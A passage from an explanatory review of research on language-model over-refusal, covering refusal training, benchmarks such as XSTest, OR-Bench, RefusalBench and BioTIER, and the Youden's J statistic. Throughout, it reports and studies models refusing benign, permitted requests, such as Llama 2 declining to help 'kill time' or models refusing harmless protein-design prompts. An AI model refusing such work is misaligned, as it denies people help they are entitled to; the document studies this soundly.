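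How researchers choose settings probably makes the problem worse. Diamant and colleagues, as is usual in this field, looked for settings that lowered the hazardous score sharply and the MMLU score only slightly. When the retain set is general Wikipedia articles and the check is MMLU, neither the training nor the choice of settings gives much weight to safe knowledge near the target.

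## Refusal training and the harmless words it ties to refusal

Unlearning can make a model fail on a harmless question that contains a word from the forget texts. Refusal training leaves the knowledge in place and teaches the model to decline harmful requests, but it can similarly make the model refuse harmless requests that share a phrase with the harmful prompts it trained on.

Developers fine-tune the model on harmful prompts, each followed by a refusal. Unlike the other habits that Rosser and Lee studied, refusal depends heavily on these particular examples. Developers usually add harmless prompts with helpful answers, so that the model doesn't learn to refuse everything. The loss combines the two:

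$$L = \alpha\,L_{\text{refuse}} + (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{answer}}$$

Here $L_{\text{refuse}}$ is the loss on the refusals, $L_{\text{answer}}$ is the loss on the helpful answers, and $\alpha$ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the balance. When $\alpha$ is 1, the model trains on refusals alone.

Both parts of the loss cover only the response, with the prompt as context, and nothing in the data marks which words made the prompt harmful. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who wants help creating a testimonial video in which actors pose as real customers. The deception makes the request harmful, but "can you help me" and "create a video" also precede the refusal, so training can tie those phrases to refusing. Xue and colleagues call such harmless cues refusal triggers.

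The helpful examples can break a false association only if they contain the same cue. Thousands of answered cooking questions would not show the model that it should help people make videos. Most models also cannot rely on unfamiliar vocabulary, as Rathi and Radford's token-filtered model may have done with medical questions, because they have read the same words in both harmful and harmless texts.

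### Testing models on harmless prompts

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) was the first test suite for this problem. It has 250 safe prompts that use the vocabulary of unsafe ones, 25 for each of ten types. The types include figures of speech such as "killing time", words with two meanings, violence in video games, and historical events. A model that answered everything would get a perfect score on these, so *XSTest* also includes 200 contrasting unsafe prompts, made with small edits to the safe ones.

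With its developers' system prompt, Llama 2 refused 38% of the safe prompts outright and another 21.6% in part. When a user asked where to buy a can of Coke, it warned about illegal drugs. It refused 24 of the 25 prompts that placed violent or criminal words in a safe setting such as a game. Without the system prompt, it refused 14% of the safe prompts outright and 15.6% in part, so training was responsible for only some of the refusals. GPT-4 refused 6.4% outright, mostly questions about the private details of fictional characters.

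Röttger and colleagues attribute these refusals to "lexical overfitting", meaning that models are too sensitive to certain words and phrases. The partial refusals fit this explanation well. Llama 2 would decline to help someone kill time at an airport and then suggest ways to pass the time there, so it had interpreted the question correctly and the word "kill" still triggered a refusal.

Refusals are also much easier to label than harmful words. Two annotators agreed on 96.4% of Llama 2's responses, with a kappa of 0.93. Kappa was about 0.6 when SemEval's annotators marked toxic spans.

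By 2024, newer models such as Llama 3 70B answered nearly all of XSTest's safe prompts properly. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a larger, harder test that was built automatically. A language model wrote harmful prompts in ten categories and rewrote each one as five milder prompts. In one rewrite, the user wants to make a realistic prop knife for a play. Three other models then voted on whether each rewrite was safe. This produced 80,000 supposedly safe prompts, including a hard set of about 1,000 that several leading models had refused. The researchers added 600 harmful prompts as a check.

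Across 32 models, those that refused more of the harmful prompts also refused more of the hard safe ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89. Most developers had evidently made their models safer partly by making them more likely to refuse in general. Newer models usually refused fewer safe prompts than their predecessors.

Cui and colleagues estimate that at most 1.8% of the prompts that pass the vote as "safe" are harmful, or about 1,400 of the 80,000. The hard set could easily contain a higher proportion, because it consists of prompts that several models refused, and refusing the harmful ones would be correct.

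### Removing the harm from training prompts

XSTest and OR-Bench show that models refuse harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, but they don't show how models learn to do this. To find out, Xue and colleagues had GPT-4o remove the harmful intent from a set of harmful training prompts and keep everything else, then checked that GPT-4o would answer each cleaned prompt. Li and colleagues had tried a similar method for FineHarm and found that the deleted words made poor token labels. Xue and colleagues' task is easier because each cleaned prompt only has to be harmless as a whole.

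The researchers fine-tuned an "uncensored" Llama 3 model, which rarely refused anything, on the original harmful prompts. They trained one version on refusals alone, and for another they set $\alpha$ to 0.2 and mixed in harmless examples from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. They also had GPT-4o reword the cleaned prompts in three steps, each further from the original. The table shows the share of prompts the model refused.

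| Test prompts | Before training | Refusals only | With general harmless data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaned prompts | 3.63% | 100% | 71.37% |
| Reworded with the same content | 3.23% | 100% | 70.56% |
| Reworded, one detail may be dropped | 3.21% | 99.60% | 64.26% |
| Reworded, any details may be dropped | 2.01% | 96.39% | 45.38% |

The 100% figure is weak evidence for refusal triggers, because a model trained only on refusals may refuse almost anything. The last column is more informative. Rewording prompts but keeping their content barely changed the refusal rate, while dropping details lowered it considerably. In this experiment, the model seems to have reacted mostly to the people, objects and actions in a prompt, not to its exact wording.

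Some of the decline may have occurred because GPT-4o's cleaning left suspicious details in the prompts, which the looser rewordings then removed. Before any of this training, Llama 2 refused 22.18% of the cleaned prompts but only 3.21% of the loosest rewordings.

Xue and colleagues then paired the cleaned prompts with helpful answers and used them as the harmless part of the training data. They had only 248 of these examples, compared with about 22,000 from Alpaca, but each closely matched a harmful prompt. The next table shows refusals of harmless prompts by the same Llama 3 model.

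| Harmless test set | Before training | General harmless data | Matched harmless data |
|---|---|---|---|
| General requests | 5.00% | 57.22% | 21.11% |
| Harmless counterparts of harmful requests | 10.00% | 96.00% | 56.00% |
| Arithmetic story problems (GSM8K) | 0% | 95.75% | 0.99% |
| Database queries | 0.80% | 99.10% | 5.40% |
| OR-Bench hard set | 16.83% | 99.85% | 59.21% |

The matched examples helped on every test set and nearly eliminated refusals of arithmetic problems, but they made the model somewhat less safe. It answered 7.95% of the harmful requests in one set, compared with 1.36% after training with the general data and 85.71% before any refusal training.

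Xue and colleagues write that their method brings refusals below the original model's level, but none of the figures in the table support this. Across all their models and training methods, refusals fell below that level in only two of twenty comparisons. After training with matched data, the model in the table still refused more than half of the harmless counterparts and the hard OR-Bench prompts.

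Refusal triggers also can't easily explain the arithmetic result. A story problem about apples has little in common with a harmful request, yet the model trained with general data refused nearly all the arithmetic problems. It may have learned a cruder rule, such as answering anything that looks like an Alpaca instruction and refusing everything else. Matched examples would make that rule useless, because the harmful and harmless prompts would look alike apart from the harm. When the researchers instead used reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model according to fixed rules, it refused no arithmetic problems even with the general data, but it still refused 98.48% of the hard OR-Bench prompts.

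The matching was important. When the researchers built the harmless examples from the two looser sets of rewordings, the model refused 54.56% and 60.34% of general requests, about as many as with Alpaca.

### How far a single word can push a model

A cleaned prompt contains many possible cues, so these experiments can't show how much any one word contributes. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, measured this for eight open models with up to 27 billion parameters. They added either a harmful word or a neutral word to the same prompt and compared the model's internal states just before it began to answer. They averaged the difference over many prompts and words to get a direction associated with refusal. They could then score any other word by how far it moved the internal state in that direction.

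The paper reports these scores for 71,583 words, using a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters. It calls the highest-scoring words "feared", though the score only measures the model's internal state. These words are mostly sexual terms, slurs and names of violent crimes.

The researchers took the ten highest-scoring words from a ranking based on ordinary harmless prompts and added them to 20 other harmless prompts, which the model had refused less than 1% of the time. Refusals rose by 37.2 percentage points more than with neutral words. In almost all of its refusals, the model treated the added word as part of the request. This makes the refusals easier to understand, because a question that ends with the name of a violent crime is puzzling.

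A second test gives better evidence of over-refusal because it keeps the meaning of the prompt the same. The researchers took harmless OR-Bench prompts that a model had refused and replaced one ordinary word in each with a synonym that had no harmful associations. Refusals fell by 3 to 28 points, depending on the model. Replacing a word that had little effect on the model's internal state changed refusals by at most 2 points. The refusals therefore depended partly on the choice of word, although most probably had other causes as well, even in the most sensitive model. Only language models checked whether the meaning had stayed the same.

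A developer couldn't turn these scores into one list of troublesome words. "Bomb" ranked in the 97th percentile when the researchers added words to harmless prompts that Qwen tended to refuse, but only in the 70th when they used prompts it normally answered. Rankings also varied among the eight models, although 60 words were in the top 1% for all of them. Zhang and colleagues did not compare models before and after safety training, so they can't say whether these associations came from refusal training or from pretraining.

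### Telling strict models from discriminating ones

A model that refuses a lot isn't necessarily good at recognising harm. Suppose two models each receive 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts, and each refuses 50 of the 100.

| | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | Total refused | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 45 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 50 | 0.8 |
| Second model | 25 of 50 | 25 of 50 | 50 | 0 |

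Their refusal rates are identical, but the second model might as well be tossing a coin. Youden's J is a statistic that separates them:

$$J = \frac{\text{harmful prompts refused}}{\text{all harmful prompts}} - \frac{\text{harmless prompts refused}}{\text{all harmless prompts}}$$

For the first model, J is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. A perfect model scores 1, a model that refuses everything or nothing scores 0, and a model that refuses harmless prompts more often than harmful ones scores below 0.

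The first fraction is recall. Unlike precision, J doesn't depend on how common harmful prompts are. This makes it useful for comparing models but can hide how users experience them. If only 100 of 10,000 requests were harmful, the first model would refuse 90 of those and 990 of the harmless ones, so more than 90% of its refusals would be mistakes. J also gives the two kinds of error equal weight, which a developer worried about catastrophic misuse might not accept.

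Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, used J to compare 19 models on biological research. They wrote 47 sets of three prompts about protein design. Each set keeps the task almost the same and changes only the target protein. The benign version uses a human protein, the borderline version a protein from a pathogen that needs careful containment, and the dual-use version a toxin or a protein from one of the most tightly controlled organisms. In May 2026, they gave each model every prompt five times, and a panel of three other models judged nearly all the responses.

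Overall, the 19 models refused 20.0% of the benign prompts, 33.6% of the borderline ones and 41.8% of the dual-use ones. Individual models refused between 0.1% and 94.6% of all prompts, and nine refused fewer than 5%. The table shows five of the stricter models.

| Model | Benign | Borderline | Dual-use | All prompts | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 54.0% | 81.7% | 46.3% | 0.79 |
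| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 91.5% | 100% | 75.0% | 0.67 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 51.9% | 87.7% | 65.8% | 0.30 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 96.2% | 100% | 90.9% | 0.23 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 97.0% | 95.3% | 94.6% | 0.04 |

Kimi refused the most prompts and barely distinguished between the levels of risk, while Grok ranked seventh in total refusals but had the highest J. The number of prompts that Claude usually refused rose by 23 from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7, and 21 of those were benign. Weidener and colleagues call this "a calibration regression, not a safety improvement". That description is accurate for their prompts, but Opus 4.6 already refused every dual-use prompt, so the test could not show an improvement. They also didn't test whether Opus 4.7 was better at resisting attempts to get around its safeguards.

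A larger doubt is whether J should count each refusal of a dual-use prompt as a success. The researchers wrote all of these prompts as legitimate research, so a model that helps hasn't obviously made a mistake. In one set, for example, the user wants a protein that binds tightly to a bacterial toxin, which is how an antitoxin works.

The researchers therefore calculated J a second way, replacing the dual-use prompts with 15 separate prompts that any careful model should refuse. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score rose from 0.13, which indicates almost no discrimination between harmful and benign prompts, to 0.92, one of the best scores among the models tested. It had refused only 17.0% of the dual-use research prompts, but it refused 96.0% of the clearly harmful ones and 3.8% of the benign ones. Readers therefore need to know what the researchers counted as harmful to interpret a J score.

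### Refusals that follow the wording

*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tests models on longer tasks in which they can open data files and run analyses. Its 61 routine tasks come from published research and often contain alarming vocabulary. In one, the user wants small proteins that bind to a cobra toxin, as a researcher developing an antivenom might. Its 46 red-team tasks are fictional and avoid obvious warning words, but each has a hazard that becomes apparent only when the model analyses the attached data.

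Wintermute and colleagues tested 16 combinations of a model and the software through which it uses tools. The combinations refused 7% to 74% of the routine tasks and 1% to 62% of the red-team tasks. Nearly all of them refused routine tasks more often than red-team tasks, which would make J negative if every routine task deserved an answer. Wintermute and colleagues do not assume this, because some developers may reasonably want to refuse a few routine tasks. They describe the routine tasks as a measure of how strict a system is.

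The two refusal rates had a correlation of 0.91 across the combinations. The researchers conclude that surface wording triggers both kinds of refusal. The correlation alone can't establish this, because it would also appear if some companies were stricter than others, as in OR-Bench. The higher rate on routine tasks is stronger evidence, since those tasks contain more of the words that a filter would flag. A direct test would change the wording and keep the task the same, as Zhang and colleagues did with smaller models.

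In RefusalBench, when the target was a harmless human protein, Anthropic's four models refused 10.1% of prompts about predicting a protein's structure but 83.6% of those about designing an enzyme. A simple list of dangerous subjects can't explain this gap, because the targets carried no known risk in either case. The kind of task must have made the difference. Weidener and colleagues think the safeguards respond to how directly someone could use the result, but they acknowledge that they didn't vary the wording enough to rule out a reaction to keywords.

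Refusal training may not cause most of these refusals, because companies also run separate filters that can block a request before the model responds. In BioSecBench-Refusal, such filters caused most refusals in most of the combinations. OpenAI's filter blocked 40% of routine tasks for GPT-5.5, while the model itself refused another 4%. In RefusalBench, 99.8% of the Anthropic models' refusals gave the same general reason, a safety policy. Weidener and colleagues therefore describe their results as measuring Anthropic's whole service and not the models alone. These tests show what a researcher using the service would experience, but not how much of it comes from words the model learned to associate with refusal.

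Letting models reason about the risk helped only a little. When Wintermute and colleagues told models that a task might be hazardous and had them decide whether to accept it, GPT-5.5 and Grok correctly refused 14.5% to 19.6% of the red-team tasks, compared with 13% when simply given the task. GPT-5.5 also refused more routine tasks, up from about 4% to 20%, though the two figures may come from different tool software. The warning may have made it more cautious in general but not much better at finding hazards. The filters blocked so many requests that the researchers consider these results preliminary.

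### Where to draw the line

A more discriminating model still needs a definition of what to refuse. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, propose a narrow one. They argue that only a tiny part of biology could help someone cause a catastrophe, and that developers should restrict that part and leave the rest open. Fifteen experts wrote 542 prompts in three groups:

| Group | Prompts | Proposed access |
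|---|---|---|
| Knowledge that could contribute to a catastrophe | 249 | Nobody, except vetted safety researchers |
| Other dual-use biomedical research | 149 | Verified scientists with institutional oversight |
| Related and general biology | 144 | Everyone |

For the first group, they also recommend removing the knowledge from the pretraining data, so that safety doesn't depend on refusals alone. The third group includes harmless questions close to the dangerous subjects, such as how to tell antibodies produced by a vaccine from those produced by an infection.

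The researchers ran each prompt ten times on 52 models. A model should refuse prompts in the first two groups when it doesn't know who the user is, but the share that models refused ranged from 5.6% to 96.4%. Models differed much less on the open group, where most answered more than 98% of the prompts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the fewest, 76.3%, and also refused more of the restricted prompts than any other model. Its mistaken refusals, and those of Claude Opus 4.7, were mostly on prompts close to the dangerous subjects, so both models refused general biology prompts at a much lower rate than open prompts overall.

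Refusing more of the restricted prompts didn't always mean refusing more of the open ones. Between May and July 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals of restricted prompts rose from 45.5% to 73.5%, while its score on open prompts changed by no more than about 2 points. The source of its refusals also shifted almost entirely from the model to a filter. GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.20 refused fewer of the restricted prompts over the same period, by 15 and 12 points respectively. A service's refusal rate may therefore change from one month to the next.

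These figures also show the limits of J. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 96.4% of the restricted prompts and 23.7% of the open ones, for a J of 0.73. In July, Gemini had a similar J of roughly 0.7, but it refused far fewer open prompts and answered far more restricted ones. Anyone choosing between the two would have to decide how many refused students and researchers are worth one refused attacker, and J provides no basis for that decision.

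The three research teams want somewhat different things from developers. Weidener and colleagues want companies to publish both how often a model refuses and how well it distinguishes levels of risk. Wintermute and colleagues argue that no single pattern of refusals is correct, because a chatbot open to anyone and a controlled service for verified scientists should follow different standards. Marshall and colleagues also want different access for different users, but think all developers should share a minimum definition of dangerous content.

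Whether a model should refuse can depend on who is asking, which the prompt alone can't establish. Giving verified scientists separate access would solve this problem. For example, one prompt in BioTIER's middle group comes from a scientist who wants help explaining to a biosafety committee why a vaccine project is necessary. Refusing it counts as correct for an unknown user but would obstruct a real vaccine researcher. Marshall and colleagues acknowledge that separate access is hard to arrange, because users can share or fake credentials, institutions differ in how well they supervise research, and proof of identity doesn't reveal intent.
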